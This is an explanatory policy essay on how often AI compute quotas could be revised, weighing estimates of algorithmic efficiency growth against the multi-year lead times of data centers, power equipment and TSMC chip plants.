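# How often to revise AI compute quotas when data centers and chip plants take years to build

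## What a compute quota limits and how fast its meaning changes

A compute quota is a ceiling on the AI computing power ("compute") that a state or firm may own, acquire or use. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centers. People who want to restrain AI development often focus on compute because it is physical and regulators can count it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large sites hold most of them. No international compute quota is in force, but there are several proposals for one, and each needs a rule for how often to revise its limits.

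Suppose a firm has permission in December 2026 to run 500,000 H100-equivalents and orders a data center to use the full allowance. (An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that performs as well as one Nvidia H100 chip, a common yardstick.) The data center takes two years to open, and in the meantime researchers find better ways to train AI models. If methods improve sixfold a year, one of the estimates below, then on opening day the 500,000 H100-equivalents will match what 18 million would have achieved when the firm placed its order. A regulator who chose 500,000 to hold AI capability at some level would by then want to permit only about 14,000.

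A firm that builds a site needs all of it running for years to recover its money, so it may not build if it expects its quota to be cut. But if the regulator promises never to cut the quota, the quota will no longer limit what it was meant to limit, even before the site opens.

### What the ceiling applies to

A stock limit caps installed chips or data center capacity. In an example from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second would let an owner keep five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s. A stock limit should count performance, because a limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power every time Nvidia released a faster one.

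A limit on yearly acquisitions caps only how many chips a holder may add. The holder keeps the chips it already has, so its total keeps growing. A holder allowed to buy 100,000 chips a year can have 300,000 after three years, minus any that wear out. Cutting the limit does the most harm to people who have already paid for land, buildings and power and are left with a data center that has no chips.

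A use limit restricts what chips do rather than the chips themselves. It can be a budget of operations, such as the $10^{21}$ a month that Barnett offers as an illustration, or a share of chip-hours. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety. A company could evade this limit by relabeling capabilities work as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that covers some harmless activities to one that misses important ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, which is roughly the record an inspector would need to check compliance.

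These limits restrict different things even when the numbers look alike. A stock limit, for instance, does not cap the size of any single training run, because an owner can run the chips for longer. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 29 days, and 10,000 do so in about nine and a half months. For a data center's investors, a cut to a use limit is usually the mildest, because the chips can be switched from research to serving paying customers. A cut to a stock limit forces the owner to switch off or sell hardware.

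Each of these quotas involves two periods that are easy to confuse. The revision interval is the time between two scheduled decisions on the quota's size. The notice period is the time between a decision to change the quota and the day the change binds. A regulator could revisit the number every six months and still give two years' notice, which would let most builders finish what they had started. A five-year interval with no notice can strand a half-built site on the day of the decision, even though it sounds steadier. Builders care mainly about whether the notice period covers their lead time, the time from ordering something to having it in operation. The regulator has to worry about the sum of the two periods, because just before a new number takes effect, the old one rests on information as old as the revision interval and the notice period combined.

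### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

How much that age matters depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given AI capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods have become four times as efficient since some base date, a training run of $10^{25}$ operations has an effective compute of $4 \times 10^{25}$. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as its much older GPT-3, but it does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From such comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows two to five times a year. Better training data may account for much of this improvement, so "algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word.

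A longer record is hard to build, since no single test lasts. A benchmark that separates this year's models is often too easy a year or two later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching 38 benchmarks together. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted a capability number to each model and a difficulty number to each benchmark, so that a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Models that never sat the same test now had places on one scale. Ho and colleagues then related capability $C$ to training compute $F$:

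$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute with the methods unchanged, and $b$ measures how good the methods are. Estimating $k$ requires models that differ only in compute. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, came close enough to this and gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Ho and colleagues used this value to calculate $b$ for other models. Among the most capable models at each date, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of $\Delta b$ reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of $\exp(\Delta b / k)$, so the compute needed fell by a factor of $\exp(0.297/0.168)$, or about six, each year.

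The weakest part of the calculation is $k$, which appears in the denominator of an exponent and is estimated from twelve models from one company. The first LLaMA generation implies a fivefold gain a year, LLaMA 2 fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They also get a higher central estimate, about nine, if they follow the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

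Estimates from other approaches vary just as widely, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites figures from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The low end comes from an earlier study by Ho and other colleagues of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. The high end comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability with less compute than any before them, and finds a gain of 16 to 60 times a year.

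That last figure describes catching up, and followers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that already exists. Which rate to use depends partly on the quota's purpose. The rate at the frontier matters for slowing the leading companies, while the catch-up rate, which is probably faster, matters for keeping a known dangerous capability away from small, unmonitored clusters. Epoch AI's best guess for all training compute is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and it warns that the guess might be different on another day.

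On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Kaplan also made the stronger claim that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than $10^{26}$ operations on one training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

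California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use $10^{26}$ FLOPs to define the frontier models whose developers have safety duties. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June the company has recommended lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$. A reporting threshold, though not a quota, is also a fixed amount of compute, and its meaning drifts in the same way. At sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction would offset about fifteen months of drift.

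The disclosure is limited evidence. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) took it as very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more.

The rate may also be rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In the autumn of 2026 the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain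 the change. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, so it is far from settled. But a doubling would have a large effect, because capability in the equation above grows with the logarithm of compute. If $b$ rose twice as fast, the yearly efficiency factor would be squared, from six to thirty-six.

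### What happens to a fixed quota

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ each year, an unchanged quota allows $g^T$ times as much effective compute after $T$ years as it did at the start.

| Years without a change | Effective size at g = 3 | Effective size at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |
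| 5 | 243 times | 7,776 times |

A quota's meaning doubles every $\ln 2 / \ln g$ years, which is 7.6 months at $g = 3$, 4.6 months at $g = 6$, and 3.6 months at Epoch AI's best guess of $g = 10$. The five-year row is somewhat doubtful because it assumes a constant rate and because any error in $g$ compounds over the period.

Holding effective compute constant means dividing the permitted compute by $g$ every year. At $g = 3$, the quota falls by two thirds a year. At $g = 6$, it falls by 83 percent a year, or 59 percent every six months, which leaves an owner with less than 3 percent of the original allowance after two years. Investors seem unlikely to finance a data center on those terms unless the chips could keep earning money in some use that the quota did not cover.

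Advance notice makes the drift worse. With yearly revisions and a year's notice, a quota can be in force two years after it was decided, by which time its effective size has grown 36-fold at $g = 6$. With monthly revisions and the same notice, it can still grow nearly sevenfold.

A regulator can, however, write the expected part of the drift into the quota from the beginning. A published schedule that shrinks the allowance sixfold a year would need no revision if efficiency really did grow sixfold a year. Builders could plan around it, though they would often decide not to build. Revisions would then only need to correct the forecast, but the corrections could still be large because estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. After two years, a quota that assumed sixfold growth would be four times too tight if efficiency had grown threefold a year, and a hundred times too loose if it had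 grown sixtyfold a year.

No one can notice such an error immediately. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the pace of AI progress suddenly doubled. When noise was moderate and the acceleration affected every model, the method detected the change within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in 38 percent of the simulations with no acceleration. A regulator who revised quotas monthly on evidence like this would often be reacting to noise.

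### Whether a cap would slow the algorithms

The arithmetic so far assumes the quota doesn't affect $g$. The main objection is that researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a tight enough cap would leave them too few chips to do so.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model of this, proposed by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If a company keeps its researchers and loses half its research compute, progress slows by 27 percent. If it loses nine tenths, progress slows by 65 percent. If the model is applied to growth rates, a $g$ of six would fall to about 3.7 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. The equation is only one way to represent the trade-off, so these numbers are illustrative, but it seems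 right that losing compute slows progress.

A cap could also reduce $g$ without stopping any experiments, because some improvements help only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations one at a time in small-scale experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they did not test added less than another tenfold. Much of the remainder seems to depend on scale. In Epoch AI's account of the same work, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Part of what looks like a yearly improvement in methods may therefore come from running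 known methods at larger scale, which a quota would prevent. The experiments were tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI is wary of extrapolating their results across five further orders of magnitude.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken $10^{26}$ operations, so the measured gain is about 3.3. If the company had used the 2026 methods with only $10^{25}$ operations, the 2025 methods would have needed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match the result, a gain of 2.5. The 2.5 figure applies under a constant quota. Davidson suspects that the difference between the two figures is small in practice, because companies probably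 measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

Barnett's July 2025 study of how much compute past innovations took is evidence against all this. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he total​ed the operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware, where the paper gave enough detail. The original Transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them took a great many chips.

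Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. Limiting developers to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting developers to eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The study counts the compute reported in successful papers. It leaves out failed experiments, much of the later testing at scale and closed laboratories' unpublished work, so it understates how much compute innovation takes. But researchers short of chips would use them more carefully, which would reduce the amount they need. Requirements are also growing, by about 2.5 times a year measured in operations and 2.1 times measured in hardware. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s.

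Even that is small compared with the quotas at issue here. After two annual cuts of 83 percent, the firm with 500,000 chips would still have about 14,000, more than ten times the projected median. It could develop most individual ideas but could not try nearly as many at once. Tadepalli's model describes this loss, which Barnett's method cannot detect. A quota of this size would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, so $g = 3$ is a more reasonable guess than $g = 6$ for a world under a tight cap. At that rate, the effective compute a fixed quota allows would still grow ninefold during a two-year build.

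## A gigawatt data center from first order to full power

A large AI data center in the United States takes about two years to build, counting from when crews begin clearing the land. The whole project takes longer. Some builders order gas turbines years before they break ground, and a campus may need another year or more to reach full power after it switches on its first computers. The damage from a quota cut depends on when in this sequence it comes.

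Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI, shows the usual order of events. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it will cost about $32 billion, including the computers, and Crusoe planned to bring it to 1.2 gigawatts (GW) two years after construction began. For comparison, Seattle uses about 1 GW on average.

### From bare land to first power

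Land accounts for around 1 percent of capital spending, and permit fees for a fraction of that, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). At the average price the paper cites, $244,000 an acre, Abilene's 875 acres would have cost about $210 million, but large plots outside the established markets sell for much less. Specialist firms often seek permits for several sites in parallel and sell the viable ones to technology companies. A builder that loses its quota at this stage can also sell its site, and a site with access to power is worth far more than bare land.

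The builder also needs electricity, and can apply for a grid connection, which often means waiting for studies and new lines, or generate power on the site. The plan at Abilene was to start with on-site gas generation and connect to the grid later. Either way, the builder has to order transformers and switchgear (the equipment that controls circuits and isolates faults), and often turbines as well. If the builder drops out at this stage, it gives up its place in several queues. A turbine slot is easy to transfer to another buyer while turbines are scarce, but a large transformer is harder to resell because manufacturers make each one to order.

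During construction, the builder starts spending money it can't get back. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that everything except the computing equipment, including engineering, concrete, cooling and generators, makes up about 20 percent of capital spending. Epoch AI's figure is nearer 30 percent. For Abilene, these shares would come to $6 billion to $10 billion. The buildings are also rather specialized. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 system holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, so builders have to pipe liquid coolant to the chips. An owner without an AI quota could rent the space to ordinary cloud customers, but they would be unlikely to pay extra for cooling they don't need.

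Dropping buildings before construction starts is much cheaper. Crusoe cut its plans for Goodnight, another Texas campus, from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

Computing equipment accounts for the other 70 to 80 percent of the cost, or $22 billion to $26 billion at Abilene, and it usually arrives last. When Epoch AI estimates timelines for other sites, it allows 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network before operation starts. Abilene received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. Its first phase, of 147 megawatts (MW), had power thirteen months after the project began, and by December 2025 the campus was running about 100,000 GB200 chips on more than 200 MW.

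The first 147 MW at Abilene were about an eighth of the planned total. If chip spending rose in proportion to power capacity, about $20 billion of it remained when the site first switched on. A quota cut then would have spared the owner much of the cost, unless it had already signed binding contracts for the chips.

### How long builds take

Epoch AI dates the stages of the largest US campuses from satellite images, permits and company statements. It dates the start of construction to when images or permits show land clearing or construction. It dates first operation to the first sign that the site is drawing power, or to when a finished building has its cooling and power equipment. The campuses take between about one year and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW.

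The dates are approximate. Epoch AI often has to infer a site's power from the cooling equipment outside, and its estimate of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two, though it was very close in the two cases where it knew the true figure. Companies also define "operational" differently. The bigger problem for a quota is that the timelines start at ground-breaking, so they leave out any years spent waiting beforehand for a turbine or a grid connection.

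Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. It moved into an existing factory, brought in mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. Its much larger successor, Colossus 2, which now belongs to SpaceX, was the world's largest AI data center in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By contrast, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a 720 MW site in Northumberland, England, to take nine years. According to its planning documents, the site will open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036.

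Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimated how long a typical build takes. They took the 23 US sites in Epoch AI's database, dropped three that had no start date, and sorted the rest by their main source of power. Sites that generated their own power took an average of 13 months from the start date to first operation, and sites that relied on the grid took 25. They then raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because they thought that queues had grown since the early projects, that Epoch AI might have picked unusually fast sites, and that xAI's methods were a poor guide to what other builders could do.

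The two adjusted figures average 24 months for the United States. The same method gives 22 months for the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war in Iran), 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. The estimates outside the United States rest on fewer projects, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only low to moderate confidence in them. All of them leave out site selection and early permits.

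They also cover only the time to first operation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow another year for even a 100 MW site to reach full power, bringing the total to 42 months for a grid-connected American site and 30 months for one with its own generators. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a fixed quota allows 16 times as much effective compute after 30 months and 47 times as much after 42.

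Under an international agreement, two years' notice of a cut would let a typical American project reach first operation before the cut took effect, but a German project started on the same day would need another year and a half. German builders would have good reason to ask for a longer notice period, or one that runs from the start of each project.

### The wait for power equipment

Long-distance lines carry electricity at much higher voltages than a data center can use, so transformers have to lower the voltage. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a study of the US market, gives an average wait of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 143 weeks for the "generator step-up" units that connect power plants to the grid. The wait for switchgear was 44 weeks. Later publications such as *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) still present these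 figures as current, but they date from the second quarter of 2025, when the wait for power transformers had just fallen by ten weeks.

More recent figures are no lower overall. The American Public Power Association cites a later Wood Mackenzie report that puts lead times for critical components at 18 to 36 months, and pv magazine (2026) reports a PwC estimate of up to four years for high-capacity transformers. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* reports an average of about 120 weeks in 2024, with large units taking 80 to 210 weeks. The average had been around 50 weeks in 2021.

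Large gas turbines take longer still. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, had 116 GW under contract at the end of June 2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). That total includes both firm orders, which commit the customer to buying a turbine, and reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule. Customers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders during the quarter, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026).

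GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in that quarter while signing agreements for 20 GW (Jaffe, 2026). At that shipping rate, the backlog would take almost ten years to clear, so the 2031 dates depend on much faster production. One quarter is a small sample, but a buyer with a 2031 slot should probably allow for some delay.

Siemens Energy's figures are more consistent. The company had a gas turbine backlog of 69 GW and shipped 6 GW in the three months to June, so the backlog would take nearly three years to clear at that rate. Its executives gave lead times of three years or more, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026).

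Waits for a grid connection vary even more, mostly by location. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, drawing largely on the International Energy Agency, put the wait for new data centers at one to three years in the United States as a whole but up to seven in Northern Virginia, the country's busiest data center region. The wait is five to seven years in the United Kingdom and up to ten in the Netherlands.

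### Why Chevron bought turbines before it had a customer

These waits can lead a company to order equipment before it has a customer or has fully committed to a project. In June 2026 Chevron (2026) announced a 20-year contract to power a Microsoft data center in West Texas from a new gas plant of about 2.67 GW. Most of the capacity will come from large GE Vernova turbines. According to Global Data Center Hub, Chevron had ordered seven of them about two years earlier, so it had a place in the turbine queue before it had a buyer for the electricity. When it signed with Microsoft, it still had not made its final investment decision, which it expected to make by the end of 2026.

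Chevron plans to deliver the first power in 2028. A rival that waited for a customer and went to GE Vernova in the same summer could have expected turbines in 2031. Ordering early carried fairly little risk, because a company that no longer wants a turbine can expect to find another buyer. In November 2026 Siemens Energy was still taking orders at a record pace, and its executives cited long-term demand from many industries besides data centers (Penrod, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, 2026).

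A quota doesn't need to stay fixed for as long as it takes to get a turbine. Someone who reserves a turbine for 2031 is betting on electricity prices at least as much as on AI, and can sell to a utility if the AI customer loses its allowance.

That stops being true once the turbines are in place. *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chevron's plant would not connect to the grid at first. If a quota forced Microsoft to switch off many of its chips, the plant would have no other customer nearby, and somebody would bear the loss for the rest of the 20 years. Microsoft would replace its chips about five times over the same period if each generation lasted four years. A grid connection would make the plant's owner much less dependent on any one quota decision.

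### What a delay costs

Builders accept these risks because being late is so expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled an imaginary 100 MW site over twelve years, added a value for what remains at the end, and discounted future income at about 6 percent a year. The site is worth roughly $10 billion. Each change below reduces that value:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
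| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that time to power, the time until a site has electricity and can operate, matters more than any other cost or policy they considered. They estimate that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American electricity price to open a year sooner. The site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and a delay postpones that income. Money already spent on construction earns nothing in the meantime. A company that develops its own models also falls behind competitors. The dollar figures probably understate that loss because they value computing time at rental prices.

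The model generously assumes that a GB200 chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that chips are in use 70 percent of the time, and that each new generation will be about as profitable as the last. It also discounts by whole years, which is why a six-month delay appears to cost more than half as much as a one-year delay.

Demand affects the site's value even more than delay does. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds 8.5 percent to the value, while a year's delay reduces it by about 5.5 percent. If a fall in revenue lowers the value at the same rate, permanently losing a little over 3 percent of revenue does as much damage as opening a year late. A builder that expected a quota cut to reduce its revenue by 5 percent would then do better to wait a year for a firm allowance.

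That makes frequent revisions costly even when the regulator leaves the quota unchanged. If builders stop work for three months before each decision to wait for the outcome, they lose about $178 million per 100 MW each time. For a gigawatt, the loss would be around $1.8 billion, assuming it scales with size, as most of the costs do. A regulator could avoid some of this loss by exempting buildings already under construction, or by announcing well in advance how far a revision can go.

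### Paying to wait less

Lead times also depend on how much a builder will pay and which drawbacks it will accept. Smaller gas turbines and piston engines are available sooner than large turbines, and a US builder can usually get on-site power within one to two years. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, take only three to four months, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe them as significantly more expensive than other on-site power.

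On-site power generally costs more than the grid, partly because the owner needs backup generators or batteries. Gas turbines also pollute the local air, which can cause trouble with regulators, so most operators use on-site power only until the grid connection arrives. It also works better for a few hundred megawatts than for several gigawatts, so a very large campus may get its first buildings running quickly and then wait years for the rest.

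Some builders can get a faster connection by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centers if those centers all cut their demand 1 percent of the time. A data center can do this by drawing on batteries or postponing work that isn't urgent. Training a model is probably easier to interrupt than serving customers, though a company racing its competitors may not want to interrupt it.

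The AI boom is helping to cause today's waits for transformers and turbines, so a strict quota would shorten them by reducing the number of new data centers. Wood Mackenzie already expects the US shortage of generator step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, as factories expand and renewable energy loses government support. A notice period based on 2026 waits could therefore be longer than builders need. It would be better to tie the period to measured lead times and update it along with the quota.

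### When a cut comes too late

Advance notice of a quota cut lets builders who have not yet bought chips stop, and lets those who have bought them use them until the cut takes effect. If chips last four years, two years' notice lets an owner run new ones for half their life. Notice helps less when a builder has finished the shell and is waiting for chips, because the builder has already spent 20 to 30 percent of the budget and earned nothing.

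The best time to announce a cut is before construction starts on the buildings it will affect. Developers build large campuses in phases, so a regulator can reduce the allowance for the fifth building without affecting the first four. The owner then loses mainly the share of land, power equipment and roads meant for the fifth.

Most contracts for this equipment are private, so the right-hand column of the table is a judgment based on the costs and resale prospects above, and it assumes that power equipment stays scarce. A worldwide cut would reduce the resale value of chips much more than that of turbines, because utilities and factories would still want turbines, while most potential chip buyers would face the same cut.

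| Component | Lead time | Latest point at which a quota cut avoids most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Varies widely | Any time before construction, since the owner can sell the site |
| Grid connection | 1–3 years in the US, up to 7 in Northern Virginia | Before work starts on new lines and substations |
| Large gas turbines | 3 years or more; 2031 for new GE Vernova reservations | Before installation, if another buyer will take the slot or the machine |
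| Large transformers | About 2–3 years, sometimes 4 | Before manufacture, because each is made to order |
| Switchgear | About 10 months in mid-2025 | Before delivery, if it suits another project |
| On-site power from small turbines or engines | 1–2 years | Even after delivery for mobile units; before installation for the rest |
| Fuel cells | 3–4 months | Before the order, which can wait until late in the project |
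| Building shell and cooling | Usually 1–2 years to first operation, including power and fitting out | Before construction starts on that building |
| Chips and racks | About 5 months from finished roof to operation, plus the wait for chips | Before the chip order becomes binding |
| Expansion to full power | About 1 year for 100 MW, often longer for 1 GW | Before the owner commits to the next phase |

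## A chip plant and the contracts that fill it

The chips in a new data center may come from a plant whose construction began four or five years earlier. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, or three to five years in total. An American data center takes 30 to 42 months to reach full power. A quota cut that gives data centers enough notice can therefore still come when a chip plant is half built.

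### Five plants in Arizona

TSMC (2020) announced its first plant in Phoenix, Arizona, on May 15, 2020, with construction planned for 2021 and production for 2024. Construction began in April 2021, and TSMC (2022) held a ceremony for the first manufacturing tools on December 6, 2022. In July 2023 the company postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. The plant still reached volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, the year first planned and about three and a half years after construction began.

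The schedule for the second plant has moved even more. TSMC had started building it by December 2022 and expected production in 2026. A later summary from NIST, a US government agency, gave 2028. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that in January 2026 TSMC brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. By October the target was the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call.

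Builders finished the second plant's structure in 2025, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) put the arrival of its tools in the last quarter of 2026. *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (Evertiq, 2025) covers the start of work on the third plant, and *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that work on the fifth started on December 4, 2026.

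| Arizona plant | Construction starts | Tools arrive | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | April 2021 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second (3 nm) | By December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Third (2 nm and A16) | Spring 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | By the end of the decade (planned) |
| Fourth | Site preparation by July 2026 | No public date | No public date |
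| Fifth | December 2026 | No public date | No public date |

The process names, such as "3 nm", label generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.

TSMC builds faster in Taiwan, or at least announces its plants later. In October 2026 it told investors it would add a 3 nm plant in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. This overstates Taiwan's advantage, because the plant joins an existing cluster and TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement. An all-new plant in Taichung for the A14 process, which comes after 2 nm, is probably a fairer comparison. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* reports that foundation work had started, with trial production due by the end of 2027 and mass production in 2028. Work began in late 2025, so the plant would take between two and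 three years to reach mass production.

TSMC hopes to cut construction time in Arizona to two years as well, according to New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years*. Those two years would cover only the building. A notice period based on Taiwanese experience would still be too short for a plant in Phoenix.

### What sets the pace

Chips have to be made in a clean room because a speck of dust can ruin them. Clean rooms take years to build, which CNAS gives as a main reason that supply responds slowly to demand. Once the building and its air and water systems work, engineers check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before they bring in production tools. According to 3DTested's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, most tools then take hours or days to install and tune, but getting the first group to work together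 takes months.

Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, take the longest to install. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Chipmakers generally order them a year or more ahead. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said that TSMC plans capacity with its tool suppliers well in advance and that he foresaw no bottleneck.

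By contrast, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in world AI compute will slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV capacity. It projects about 700 EUV machines by 2031, and calculates that half of their capacity could produce chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI computing between 2026 and 2031. These figures are rough, because the machine count builds on one analyst's estimate and the growth path partly on unpublished work. But a regulator can still estimate an upper limit on chip output several years ahead by counting EUV machines and plants under construction, which is much harder to do for algorithms.

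Once the tools are running, each customer has to qualify its own designs on the new line by checking that the chips work and that enough of them are good. Customers start planning long before that. Wei said in July 2026 that developing a process like A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years in total.

TSMC has some quicker ways to increase output. It is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips, and it shifts work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. CNAS adds that TSMC has pushed its 3 nm machines past their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance.

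### The parts around the logic chip

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory dies stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. Advanced packaging joins the memory and logic, and a layered board called a substrate connects the package to the rest of the server. A shortage of any one of these delays the finished chip.

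Memory makers have been slow to expand because past booms have ended badly for them. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three main ones today: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. These three cut investment in new plants in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on memory, and were short of capacity by 2026. SK Hynix's chief executive has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

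If a quota limited AI chips, these companies could use the same silicon wafers to make ordinary memory for phones and computers. But a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and AI now accounts for most demand for DRAM, the class of memory that includes both. A large cut would put a great deal of ordinary memory on the market at once, and its price would probably collapse.

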